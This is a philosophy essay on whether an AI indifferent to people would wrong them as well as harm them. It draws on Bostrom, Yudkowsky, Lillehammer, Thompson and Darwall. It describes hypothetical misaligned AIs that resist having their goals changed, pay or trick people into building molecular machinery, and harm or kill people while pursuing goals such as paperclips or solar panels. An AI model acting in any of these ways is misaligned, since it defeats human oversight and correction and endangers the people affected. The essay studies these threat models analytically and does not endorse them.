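# Can Indifference Wrong Us? The Ethics of Not Caring and the Risk from Powerful AI

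## The worry about an AI that does not care about people

Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill every human being without any ill will. They think the danger comes from a machine that pursues some goal, needs land, energy and materials for it, and gives no weight to the people who depend on the same things. Human deaths would be a by-product, as the deaths of field mice are a by-product of ploughing. This raises the moral question of whether such a machine would wrong the people it killed or would only be dangerous to them, as a flood is.

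The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and famous version of the worry in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a *superintelligence* as a mind that is far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom ruled out the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect that someone could, for example, hold a conversation with.

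Bostrom then warned against assuming that such a mind would want what people want. It might have a single, quite arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist every attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom described how a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine begins turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The passage mentions no battle or victims, so readers have to infer what happens to the people on Earth.

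Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine would keep a goal as silly as making paperclips. An agent judges its options by how well they serve its current goals. If its top goal is X, rewriting itself to want Y is a bad option, because its later self would do less for X. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, since a machine that started out friendly to people would have the same reason to stay friendly, but the argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It applies only to an agent with one clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom doubted that humans have one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

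The best-known statement of the worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence appears in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. In *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several mailing lists on 4 June, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to point out gross mistakes in the chapter while there was still time to fix them. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, dated 31 August 2006, already contains the sentence.

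In that draft, it comes at the end of an argument about speed. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that come back, and uses the resulting molecular machinery to build better machinery, all in about a week. Yudkowsky offered this as one imaginable route and supposed that a faster thinker would find a better one. By the end, the AI can rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, whatever that is. Yudkowsky argued that this would be fatal for people if the AI did not specifically take into account what the rearrangement does to living things, even if it had no motive to harm anyone.

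Earlier in the draft, Yudkowsky had written almost the same thing about natural selection, that it isn't friendly, doesn't hate you and won't leave you alone. Natural selection has no mind, and nobody thinks it is unjust to the organisms it harms. In both places Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from predicting an inhuman process by asking what a human would do. Whether the process can do wrong doesn't affect that warning, but it matters a great deal to the moral question.

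The idea soon became a slogan. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) headed a section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. The more plausible danger, they thought, was that AIs may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. A superintelligent AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would be unlikely to survive if another use of that energy served its goals better than keeping them alive. By 2016 Yudkowsky's remark had merged with the paperclip example. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny, one of which was that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you but can use your atoms. That version leaves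 out the part about love, which matters because something that doesn't hate us may still be fond of us, and Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that neither hates nor loves us.

The claim is still current. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, he and Yudkowsky write that a smarter-than-human AI built in a rush would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. Whether they are right is a separate dispute,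 but the danger they describe does not depend on an AI hating people.

### Some terms

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. In his draft, Yudkowsky illustrates how this can happen with a small-scale story that he warns may never have taken place. Researchers for the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using fifty photographs of tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network then sorted a hundred new photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. This network has no goals to speak of, but the same mistake in training a system that does have goals would make that system misaligned.

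An AI can be misaligned or indifferent without being both, though the two are easy to confuse. Bostrom worried that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves. If it did exactly what they wanted and gave no weight to anyone else, it would be aligned with its makers and indifferent to the rest of humanity. An AI that cared about human welfare but misunderstood it would be misaligned without being indifferent. It might bring about what Bostrom called a "false utopia", in which something essential to human flourishing had been permanently lost.

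To *harm* a being is to make it worse off, whether or not anyone has acted wrongly. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing bakery harms its owner, but is entitled to do so. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog is sentient because it can feel pain, for example, while an alarm clock is not.

A *moral patient* is a being to whom others can owe duties, or whose interests matter morally for its own sake, such as a newborn baby. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) count as a moral patient anything that can be better or worse off in a morally significant way, and they allow for other ways of being one. They ask whether AI systems might soon be moral patients. This section is instead about the threat AI might pose to people, whose status as moral patients nobody in this debate doubts.

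A *moral agent* is a being that can have duties and can act rightly or wrongly. An adult who borrows a neighbour's bicycle is a moral agent, because she has a duty to return it. A baby is not yet a moral agent, because it has no duties to anyone, although its parents have many duties to it.

The word "agent" can mislead here, because people who write about AI use it for any system that pursues goals. Bostrom suggested thinking of a superintelligence as an "autonomous agent", meaning that it could take the initiative and make its own plans. A being might do all of that and still not be the kind of thing that has duties. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence could be better than humans at answering moral questions, so far as reasoning and evidence can settle them. The paperclip machine might then know more about ethics than any philosopher and still make paperclips. The definition of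 a moral agent leaves open whether knowing about duties in this way amounts to having them.

### Four deaths on a mountain road

Suppose a landslide buries a woman walking along a mountain road. This is terrible for her and her family, but no one did this to her. Her family may rage at the mountain, but they have no complaint against it.

Suppose instead that a wolf kills her. The wolf noticed her, followed her and attacked because it was hungry, so her death comes from a harmful act and not only from a bad event. Still, few people would say that the wolf broke a duty. The villagers might shoot it, but if they thought clearly, they would say they did so to protect themselves, not because the wolf deserved it.

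Or suppose that a driver reading a message on his phone runs her over. He has nothing against her and doesn't know she is there. He still does something wrong as well as harmful, because he could have watched the road and owed that to the people on it. Many would add that he wrongs her in particular, a further claim that needs an account of what it is to owe something to a particular person.

In the last version, the driver knows her, waits for her and runs her over because he wants her dead. He is a murderer who acts from malice, the wish for another person to come to harm.

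The woman dies in every version. The versions differ in whether anything acted, whether it had a duty to act otherwise, and whether it wanted her to suffer or die. If Yudkowsky is right that "it doesn't hate you", the AI is unlike the murderer, but it could still be like the landslide, the wolf or the careless driver. His remark therefore settles little, because the careless driver didn't hate the woman but still had a duty to act otherwise.

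None of these comparisons fits very well. A superintelligence would act towards a goal, unlike a landslide, and it might understand what it was doing to people and why they objected, which no wolf does. The careless driver would have braked if he had looked up, but the paperclip machine sees the woman on the road and keeps going. In that respect it seems worse than he is, at least if it can be morally better or worse at all.

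### Four questions

The worry about an indifferent AI therefore contains several questions, and people who argue about it do not always say which one they are answering.

- *Would an indifferent AI harm people?* This is mostly a matter of prediction. It depends on what the AI wants, how much power it has, and whether people are in its way.
- *How bad would that be?* Here the answer depends on how many people die or lose out, and on what else goes with them. It may also depend on whether a death is worse when somebody is to blame for it, which is a point on which people disagree.
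- *Would the AI wrong the people it harmed?* For that it would have to be something that can owe them duties, and it would have to have broken one.
- *Who would be answerable?* If the AI cannot be, the people who built it, sold it or switched it on may be. They may be answerable even if the AI is too.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Suppose that a water company puts an AI in charge of its reservoirs and tells it to keep costs down. The engineers switch it on even though they know it cut off whole villages in trials. During a dry summer, the AI calculates that one hill village costs more to supply than it pays, and stops the pumps. Three people die. The AI has done grave harm, though far short of human extinction. Suppose also that the system, like a wolf, cannot have duties. Then it has not wronged the villagers, but the engineers very probably have,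 and they should be held accountable for the deaths.

If it rains on the afternoon the pumps stop, the village tanks fill up, nobody goes thirsty, and the AI has harmed no one. But the engineers took the same risk with the villagers' lives, and most of the criticisms of them still stand. If the AI, unlike a wolf, can have duties, the villagers might have a complaint against it too, even though they were unhurt.

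## What indifference is and how it differs from malice

People usually call an AI that neither hates them nor loves them "indifferent". The word has several meanings, and one of the most common does not fit the AI in these stories. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer distinguishes three meanings in *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference* (2017).

A man may be indifferent to his colleague's pain in the sense that he takes no interest in it, either because he hasn't noticed it or because he has noticed and is unmoved. Indifference can also mean unimportance, which is a property of the thing rather than of the person considering it. For example, it is a matter of indifference whether someone drove past an odd or an even number of traffic lights on the way home. People can be wrong about what is unimportant, as a man would be if he thought his own future health didn't matter. Indifference can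 also mean neutrality, the lack of a preference between two things, such as fish and veal for lunch. Neutral people need not be uninterested, since, as Lillehammer points out, someone could be neutral between two things while thinking them the two most important in the world.

The worry about AI concerns a lack of interest, and it is a mistake to hear neutrality in it. A machine that was neutral about whether people lived or died would have no reason to kill them. The paperclip machine has a use for their atoms, and so it prefers them dead, much as a builder prefers an empty site. (Decision theorists call an agent indifferent when it prefers neither of two options, and "utility indifference" in AI design is a proposal for building a machine that gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown, but neither has anything to do with caring about people.)

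From here on, calling an agent indifferent to people, without qualification, means that their interests carry no weight of their own in what it does. Such an agent may still serve those interests as a means to something else. A farmer who feeds his pigs well only because fat pigs sell for more is serving their interests, but he would stop if thin pigs sold for more.

### Indifferent to what, and in what way

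Lillehammer breaks every state of indifference into four parts. The *subject* is whoever is indifferent, and the *object* is what the subject is indifferent to. The *orientation* is how the subject fails to be concerned, and the *context* is the situation, including what the subject believes about it. For example, a man can be indifferent to his investments by never thinking about them, by thinking about them without worrying, or by worrying but never doing anything. He may care what they will be worth in five years but not what happens to them in the next five minutes. It also matters whether he thinks the economy is booming or knows it is collapsing.

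To describe an AI as indifferent, we therefore need to say what it is indifferent to. The AI that ran the reservoirs didn't care about the villagers' thirst, but it did care about their water bills.

Lillehammer allows that a company, a church or a whole system of punishment can be indifferent, so long as it makes sense to describe it as acting for reasons or aiming at something, in a way that opens it to ethical criticism. Kidneys don't qualify, because they have a function but nobody criticises them ethically. He does not try to draw a strict line, and whether an AI qualifies depends partly on whether it can be a moral agent. But his basic definition is broad enough to cover almost any AI. A subject is indifferent to something, in a certain way, if the subject would be no different in that way whether the thing were so or not. For example, someone is completely indifferent to the suffering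 of animals in slaughterhouses if it makes no difference to what he thinks, feels or does. By this standard everybody is indifferent to most of the universe, which Lillehammer accepts as a harmless result.

Concern doesn't require warm feelings. A surgeon who feels nothing for her patients may still get up at three in the morning, unpaid, because one of them is bleeding. She is not indifferent in the relevant sense, because she acts on the patient's need. Lillehammer makes a similar point about someone who helps another person very reluctantly, having decided that the other person doesn't deserve to be abandoned. An AI could likewise give weight to people's interests without having feelings, or it might show every sign of sympathy while giving those interests no weight.

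Lillehammer calls indifference *epistemic* when the subject does not notice something or form beliefs about it, and *practical* when the subject lacks a feeling or motive. The two often go together, because people who don't care about something, such as the environmental effects of oil drilling, have little reason to learn about it. Refusing to make up one's mind can also have much the same effect as not caring. Lillehammer imagines a sceptic who will not say whether enslaved children have the same talents and hopes as their owners. The sceptic does not defend slavery, but he will always lack at least one premise needed to argue against it.

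Indifference also depends on what the subject would do if things were different. Suppose a man ignores his neighbour's sadness while she bears it in silence. He might take notice if she complained, or only if she asked for help, or only if she paid him. If only money would move him, we might say that he cares about the money and not about her. Lillehammer asks what we should then say about a diligent psychiatrist, who is also paid to attend to people's sadness. He offers no formula for how many of these imagined situations count. He thinks people's answers will depend partly on their ethical views, for instance about how one should respond to a request for help.

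An AI's good treatment of people is therefore weak evidence that it cares about them. Suppose the water company's AI supplies every village for ten years because every village pays. It has harmed nobody, and an AI that cared about the villagers might have done the same. The difference appears when a village stops paying. Anyone who wants to know whether the AI is indifferent has to find out what it would do in a dry summer before one comes.

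### The priest and the Levite

In the Gospel of Luke, robbers attack a man on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho and leave him half dead. A priest sees him, crosses the road and walks on. So does a Levite, a member of the tribe that served in the Temple. Then a Samaritan, whose people were on uneasy terms with their neighbours, bandages the man's wounds, takes him to an inn and pays for his care. Luke does not explain why the first two did not stop. Lillehammer, in *Who Is My Neighbour?* (2014), suggests four explanations, each of which would mean they had a different vice.

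Perhaps they were too lazy to care, which Lillehammer calls *apathetic* indifference. This kind of indifference serves no purpose of theirs and expresses no opinion of the wounded man. Apathy is sometimes excusable, because grief or violence can leave a person unable for a time to see any reason to care about things, but laziness is not much of an excuse.

Or perhaps they were in a hurry, and cared so much about reaching their destination that they didn't notice the man, or noticed him but disregarded him in deciding what to do. This is *blinkered* indifference. They had a purpose, but the man played no part in it, and they would have hurried past a fallen tree in the same way. Lillehammer connects this vice with large organisations, where people divide up the work, follow instructions and may lose sight of the harm they do together. Some critics of modern society think that bureaucracy inevitably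 has this effect. Lillehammer is sceptical, because officials can still question an order, refuse it or quietly subvert it.

They may instead have ignored the man because he belonged to another community. In *exclusionary* indifference, something about the victim helps serve the indifferent person's ends. For example, ignoring outsiders can show loyalty to one's own side. Lillehammer also includes the competitor who ignores a rival's serious injury because it gives him a chance to win. Exclusionary indifference does not require a low opinion of anyone. A child whose parents have taught her never to speak to strangers of a certain kind may have no views about them.

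The last possibility is that the priest and the Levite thought people like the injured man unworthy of concern. This is *negating* indifference, in which the subject denies the victim a moral standing that he really has. Lillehammer finds many examples in racist language, which describes its victims as less than human. When racists go further and treat these people's existence as undesirable, he thinks the more natural word for their attitude is hostility, not indifference.

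These vices can overlap. A priest who hurries past a stranger, but would have stopped for another priest, is probably guilty of more than one of them. They are still worth telling apart because they respond to different treatment. A charity that shows television viewers the face of one hungry child assumes that the viewers are lazy or distracted, and that seeing the child clearly will move them. This often works, but not on a viewer who has already seen such children clearly and thinks they don't matter. Lillehammer observes that closeness can make things worse, since people may find it harder to help a destitute family that has moved in nearby than a child in a distant country who will never be their neighbour.

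### Harmless indifference

All these vices resemble acceptable forms of indifference, which Lillehammer describes in *Minding Your Own Business?* (2014). Nobody has a duty to take an interest in the fiftieth message in a spam folder. A footballer taking a penalty does well to ignore the opposing fans' hateful songs, and a writer with a conference paper to finish may rightly decide that tonight's pub quiz does not matter. People of different religions sometimes live together in peace partly because each group leaves the other's beliefs alone.

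Some jobs require indifference. A football referee should be neutral about which team wins, and should set aside any preference until the match is over. A corrupt referee may also be indifferent, but to the wrong thing. Somebody has paid him to favour one team, so he does not care which team deserves to win. A university admissions tutor does nothing wrong by ignoring what applicants like to eat, and a government official who ignores a client's class or religion may be doing what fairness requires.

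A good referee and a fair official are indifferent to something *about* a person, not to the person. If a player collapses, the referee stops the match. Lillehammer similarly describes the moment when an official has to see a client as another human being in urgent need. He adds that virtuous indifference to someone would normally include not wanting them to come to harm. Even this is not always enough, he says, because a person who minds his own business leaves others exposed to attackers and natural disasters.

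Norman Geras, a political philosopher whom Lillehammer discusses, imagined a contract under which nobody helps anybody in danger and nobody can expect help in return. He thought that relations between most people are close to this. Lillehammer agrees that such a contract, without limits, would be repugnant, but denies that everyone who ignores another person on some occasion has implicitly signed it. For example, a referee can want to be neutral between the teams during a match and still want drowning people to be rescued.

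A machine that marks examination papers without knowing the candidates' names has something like a referee's indifference, which is a point in its favour. Unlike a referee, who would stop a match in an emergency, the paperclip machine would carry on through one.

### Malice, cruelty and carelessness

Lillehammer notes that a person can stop being indifferent to something by becoming either fond of it or hostile to it. Malice is a form of hostility. *Cokelet Reviews Bommarito, Inner Virtue* summarises the philosopher Thomas Hurka's theory, which treats vice as a matter of loving what is bad, hating what is good, or being indifferent. A malicious person loves another person's harm, which is bad, and wants it for its own sake.

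One way to tell malice from indifference is to imagine that the victim had never been there. The murderer on the mountain road would have had no reason to go out that evening if the woman had stayed at home. The paperclip machine would have made just as many paperclips on an empty planet, and perhaps more, since nobody would have tried to switch it off.

Indifference is not necessarily the milder fault. In *Wickedness Redux*, Barry examines the idea that the worst people knowingly do evil for its own sake, and objects that it does not fit the people almost everyone calls evil. Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, said he had acted in order to survive. Hannah Arendt thought that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps, had no motives beyond his own advancement. Barry thinks moral indifference is much closer to what makes such people evil. Stangl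 had strong reason to lie about himself, and wanting to do evil differs slightly from malice, since a malicious person may believe his victim deserves to suffer. But Barry needs only the weaker claim that some people have done terrible things without aiming to do evil, which is hard to deny.

Contempt is a low opinion of someone, and it often goes with negating indifference. But a man can feel contempt without being indifferent, for example if he follows the life of someone he despises with great interest and enjoys that person's failures. Cruelty can involve either malice or indifference. Typically a cruel person wants or enjoys the suffering he causes. But an interrogator who hurts a prisoner only to get a name out of him is surely cruel too, even if he would happily use a painless drug that worked equally well. He studies the prisoner's pain closely but gives it no weight in itself, so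 he is cruel and indifferent without being malicious.

Carelessness and weakness differ from both indifference and malice. Aristotle recognised two basic kinds of immorality, wickedness and moral weakness. In *Immorality* (1984), Ronald Milo argued that there are at least six. The priest on the road to Jericho could have been guilty of any of them, depending on what he thought and wanted.

| Milo's type | Does the priest think it wrong to walk on? | Why he walks on |
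|---|---|---|
| Perverse wickedness | No, he thinks it right | He believes that God is punishing the man and that nobody should interfere |
| Moral negligence | No, though he thinks it wrong to abandon the wounded | He takes the man for a sleeping drunk |
| Amorality | He has no view | He has no moral principles about helping strangers |
| Moral weakness | Yes | He means to stop, but his fear of the robbers gets the better of him |
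| Preferential wickedness | Yes | He has some wish to do right, but a stronger wish to be home for dinner |
| Moral indifference | Yes | He doesn't care that it is wrong |

Barry points out that moral negligence in Milo's sense may be an innocent mistake. In law, negligence is a culpable failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take, as when the driver reads his phone. The driver may not be indifferent to anyone, and what he did may horrify him for the rest of his life. The weak priest may also care a great deal, and feel ashamed for the rest of his journey.

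The priest who preferred his dinner is probably the most familiar figure in the table. Milo's *Virtue, Knowledge, and Wickedness* (1998) contrasts people like him, who have some concern for others but less than they should, with a psychopath too emotionally deprived to feel any. Milo thinks the weaker concern is quite common and the psychopath is rare. Much of what people call indifference, in business for instance, is probably concern outweighed by the desire for money. Lillehammer would not call this indifference, because he holds that a person who cares about something even slightly is not indifferent to it in that respect. An AI that cared about people a little would not be indifferent to them either, however badly it treated them.

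Milo's morally indifferent person also doesn't care about wrongness, while the worry about AI is that a system like the paperclip machine doesn't care about people. Someone can have either kind of indifference without the other. A woman who steals medicine for a sick friend may know that it is wrong and not mind, yet love her friend. A strict official may care intensely about doing right but not at all about the people in the queue. Some philosophers doubt that moral indifference is possible, because they think anyone who really believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. But Milo thinks a person can say "So what?" about an act they sincerely judge to be wrong.

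### Three AIs in a valley

Imagine three AIs that each want to cover an inhabited valley with solar panels and have the machinery to do it. In each case, the people in the valley lose their homes and some of them die.

The *blind* AI does not know that people exist. It has a detailed model of the slope, the soil and the hours of sunshine, and it treats the houses as uneven ground. Its indifference is epistemic, like that of somebody who steps on an insect without seeing it. If it has never formed beliefs about people, its indifference is closest to the apathetic kind. If it leaves people out of its model because a simpler model lets it plan faster, its indifference is closer to the blinkered kind.

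We can't tell from the blind AI's conduct whether it is also practically indifferent. Its makers might have given it a strong aversion to killing people but failed to teach it what people look like from the air. In that case it would stop at once if it recognised them, as the careless driver would have.

The *watchful* AI knows who in the valley will resist, who is too ill to travel, and how frightened the children will be. It is indifferent only in how it acts on this knowledge. It sends in the bulldozers on market day because fewer people will be at home to block the road.

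To ignore people, in the ordinary sense, is to pay them no attention or to carry on as though they were not there. The watchful AI may pay the inhabitants closer attention than anyone ever has, and it changes its plans whenever they change theirs. It would therefore be misleading for them to complain that the AI is ignoring them, and useless to shout louder. Their fear greatly affects what the AI does, because frightened people behave in certain ways, but the AI gives no weight to the fact that fear is bad for them. Lillehammer describes an attentive but cold-hearted observer of insects, and the interrogator attends to his prisoner in much the same spirit.

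Lillehammer devised his four vices mainly with humans in mind, and they fit the watchful AI only loosely. Each is a failure to care about something one ought to care about, and it is a further question whether there is anything an AI ought to care about. Blinkered indifference is the closest fit, because the AI's lack of concern serves its goal and doesn't express a judgment about the inhabitants. But a blinkered person overlooks the harm he does or gives it too little attention, while this AI can list all the harm it does. It might be better to call the AI apathetic, since it never had any concern for people to set aside. If it lets a fever spread through the valley because sick people resist less, its indifference becomes exclusionary. Even then it is not malicious, since it wants them to be ill only as a means, and an empty valley would have served its goal just as well.

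The *dismissive* AI has considered whether people matter and concluded that they do not, perhaps because it thinks that only minds as powerful as its own have moral standing. This is negating indifference, and it involves a mistake about moral standing that the watchful AI need not make. If people really had no moral standing, the dismissive AI would not be at fault.

People in the valley might be unable to tell the watchful AI from the dismissive one, since both could lay the same panels in the same order. If somebody found a flaw in the argument that people do not matter, the dismissive AI might stop, at least if the argument had guided it and was not an excuse for taking useful land. The watchful AI might have agreed all along that people matter and that clearing the valley was wrong. If so, it would resemble Milo's morally indifferent person, and a better argument would not change what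 it did. The dismissive AI does not think it is doing anything wrong, so in Milo's scheme it is closer to perverse wickedness or amorality.

Most of the AIs in the best-known arguments keep track of people. Yudkowsky's machine has to get someone to mix its vials, through payment or trickery, and Bostrom's has to deal with people who want to change its goal. A machine that had never noticed people could do neither, and it would be easier to stop because it would not anticipate human interference.

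## What it means to wrong someone, and whether ignoring them can do it

The watchful AI in the valley knows all about the inhabitants and clears their land anyway, and some of them die. Someone who condemns it might mean either that it did something wrong or that it wronged the inhabitants, which is a different complaint. If a builder cuts down an old oak that the council protects, he does something wrong, but most people wouldn't say he has wronged the oak.

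The philosopher Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), illustrates the difference with a woman he calls Sylvia. It would be wrong to kill Sylvia to move up one place on the waiting list for law school. By common sense, it would also be wrong to kill her so that surgeons could give her organs to five dying patients, or to satisfy a tyrant who would otherwise murder several other people. You have a duty *to Sylvia*, and it limits what you may do for anyone else's sake. The objection to killing her can't be that murders are bad events to be minimized, since in the tyrant's case killing her would prevent several.

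Thompson sets out two lists of judgments. The main entries are these, where X and Y are people and A is something that X might do:

| Doing wrong | Wronging someone |
|---|---|
| X did wrong in doing A | X wronged Y by doing A |
| X has a duty to do A | X has a duty to Y to do A |
| X has a right to do A | X has a right against Y to do A |

Only the judgments on the right have a place for a second person. The judgments on the left can mention other people, but only in describing what X did, just as they could mention a rare bird or an old building. Suppose somebody asks you an unjustly prying question and you answer with a lie. Thompson thinks you might well be ashamed of lying, but that you don't seem to have wronged the person who pried.

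It matters whether an act wrongs someone in particular, because that person can do things that nobody else can. Stephen Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, points out that only the person to whom you made a promise can release you from it, and only the victim of a wrong can forgive it. In civil law the victim decides whether to sue, whereas the state may prosecute a crime that the victim would rather forget. An apology also needs somebody to receive it. If a woman finds a sincere confession in the diary of the man who hurt her, he has not yet apologized to her.

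People can be harmed without being wronged, as when a baker loses customers to a better shop. They can also be wronged without being harmed. Suppose a friend promises to drive Sylvia to the airport but can't be bothered to get up, and she misses a flight that crashes. He has broken a duty to her even though doing so saved her life. She may be too relieved to mind, but it is up to her whether to let the matter drop.

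### What gives a duty its direction

When you owe a duty to Sylvia, she has a claim-right against you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about what explains the direction of such a duty, that is, why you owe it to Sylvia and not to her neighbours or the world at large.

Joseph Raz looked for the explanation in Sylvia's interests. On his definition, which Thompson quotes, X has a right against Y if X can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of X's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding Y to be under a duty. Sylvia's interest in staying alive is strong enough to put you under a duty not to kill her, so killing her would wrong her. The baker's rival has no such duty to him, because the baker's interest in keeping his customers is too weak to create one.

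This definition may be too broad. Frances Kamm, whom Thompson cites, imagines that you have a duty to pray to God for a sick person's recovery. The sick person's interest in getting well is the reason for the duty, but she might still have no right to have you relate to God in that way. Thompson suspects that Raz's definition works only if "sufficient reason" already means the special kind of reason that ties two people together. If so, Raz has assumed part of what he set out to explain.

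Darwall starts from what people may demand of each other. In his view, you owe a duty to someone if, and only if, breaking it without excuse would warrant that person's resentment. A victim who resents a wrongdoer, unlike one who feels only disgust or contempt, makes a demand of him and presupposes the authority to make it. Darwall borrows from Joel Feinberg an imaginary place called Nowheresville, where people think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless he doesn't mind. They treat his not minding as one more fact to take into account and have no idea that he could give or refuse permission, so on Darwall's account they understand that an act can be wrong but not that it can wrong someone.

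If a man stamps on your foot, anyone may blame him, and Darwall thinks they do so as representatives of the moral community. You also have an authority of your own, to demand an apology or to forgive him. Darwall argues that your authority could not exist without the community's, because a man who truly accepts your complaint must also accept that what he did was wrong from anyone's point of view. This is uncomfortable for people who think your claim should be enough by itself. On Darwall's account, it also makes no sense to address a demand to something that could never recognise it as legitimate, so a wolf owes us nothing, and the same may be true of some machines.

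The proposal that fits indifference best is Giulio Fornaroli's. In *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them*, he argues that people wrong others by *moral neglect*: they show that they do not take another person's moral status seriously enough, and they give it too little weight when they decide what to do. Neglect can come from distraction as well as spite. The driver who reads his phone neglects the woman on the road, because he would have looked up if he had taken her moral status seriously.

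An agent can be guilty of moral neglect while thinking about its victims all day, as the watchful AI does. Neglect depends on whether the victims' status limits what the agent is prepared to do to them. Even a kind agent can fail this test. A son who secretly sells his mother's house for her own good may care deeply about her interests, but he has not let her right to decide stop him. The weak point of this account is that it does not settle how much concern is enough. People who disagree about whether it is wrong to ignore a stranger usually disagree about how much concern a stranger is due.

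Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Mark Nelson argues that they can therefore think of a moral offence as an offence against the total, but never as one against a particular victim. *Wronging for Utilitarians* (2015) replies that utilitarians can value Sylvia's welfare and her neighbour's as separate goods, each for its own sake, rather than as contributions to a single total. On this view, an agent who gives too little weight to Sylvia's welfare, and so harms her unjustifiably, wrongs her in particular.

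Nelson had considered an answer like this and thought it would make a victim of everyone whom an act unduly leaves worse off, however indirectly. *Wronging for Utilitarians* partly accepts this consequence. If a man harms Bob knowing that Claire will suffer serious harm as a result, he plausibly wrongs Claire too. Bob usually seems the more obvious victim because the man has Bob in front of him and must be especially unconcerned about Bob to go ahead.

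This gives utilitarians an account of wronging, but it doesn't support the common-sense view that killing Sylvia for her organs wrongs her. If her organs would save five people, with no bad effects elsewhere, a utilitarian may say that killing her gives her welfare its due weight and therefore does not wrong her. That dispute matters little in the case of the paperclip machine, which gives no weight to anyone's welfare. If the machine can have duties, utilitarians and their opponents can agree that it wrongs each person it kills.

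### Lombards, Martians and machines

Raz's definition requires only that a victim have the capacity for rights and a strong enough interest. Thompson argues that a duty to someone also requires both people to belong to a group whose members can normally understand the connection between them, each from their own side. One person thinks "I owe it to her not to do this", the other thinks "he owes it to me", and it must be no accident that the two thoughts match. A baby can still be a victim because it belongs to a group whose members normally develop such thoughts.

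Thompson illustrates this with two imaginary peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, whose laws and languages are identical by coincidence. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, perform the ceremony for making a contract, and go home believing that it binds them. Thompson says there is no contract, because one has in mind a claim under Lombard law and the other a duty under Schlombard law, and no law covers them both.

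If moral duties work the same way, something must connect the wrongdoer to the victim. Thompson considers three candidates, from Hume, Aristotle and Kant, which have very different consequences for a mind unlike ours.

Hume thought that justice rests on a convention or shared practice. People who have grown up in the practice can wrong one another, but only sympathy restrains how they treat outsiders. Thompson finds this intolerable, because it implies that kindly imperialists would wrong nobody if they killed a few stubborn outsiders to bring the rest the benefits of a more advanced society. On Hume's view, a visitor from space would also be outside every human practice, so neither side could wrong the other on first meeting. A machine trained on human writing is a harder case. It might have joined the practice, or it might know about duties only from outside, as an anthropologist knows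 the marriage laws of the people she studies.

For Aristotle and his followers, the link is human nature. Human beings normally develop a sense of what they owe one another, much as they normally develop hands. This explains how Stalin, who reportedly had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot, could wrong them whatever the laws and customs of the time. But Martians are not human, so they lack this link to us. Thompson suggests that an Aristotelian could still condemn the killing of a Martian by appeal to virtues other than justice. That would not help a human whom a Martian was about to kill, because Martians might not have those virtues. An AI would be in the Martian's position unless it came to share some practice with people that linked them.

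Kant's answer is the broadest. Every creature that reasons about what to do is subject to the same moral law, so two of them can wrong each other even if they evolved in different galaxies. Thompson puts this in terms of reasoning animals, so a Kantian would have to decide whether a machine that makes plans is a reasoner in the same sense. If it is, the paperclip machine could wrong us, and its failure to see this would mean that something was blocking a capacity it had. Thompson's only objection comes from a mild naturalism, but he thinks that is enough to cause serious trouble, because it is unclear why every reasoner, however it came about, would tend to recognise the claims of others. Anyone who finds Bostrom's orthogonality thesis plausible will probably find Kant's view hard to believe, although the thesis does not strictly rule out this tendency, since a machine could have it and never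 act on it.

Thompson leaves this puzzle unsolved. One way out is to doubt the requirement that produced it. Darwall, who adopts much of Thompson's framework, allows that people might have duties to other animals, which owe them nothing in return. If a rider can wrong his horse, which belongs to no group whose members think about duties, then the victim doesn't have to share such thoughts with the wrongdoer. It would still matter a great deal whether the wrongdoer could think about duties.

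### Ignoring someone who needs nothing

Even if an AI can have duties to people, it might not break one merely by ignoring them. Human cases are the best guide to whether it would.

Suppose a man walks past a woman reading on a park bench and doesn't notice her. She needs nothing from him, and any interest she has in attracting his attention is too slight to give him a duty. It would be absurd for her to resent him. He can take her moral status perfectly seriously without paying her any attention.

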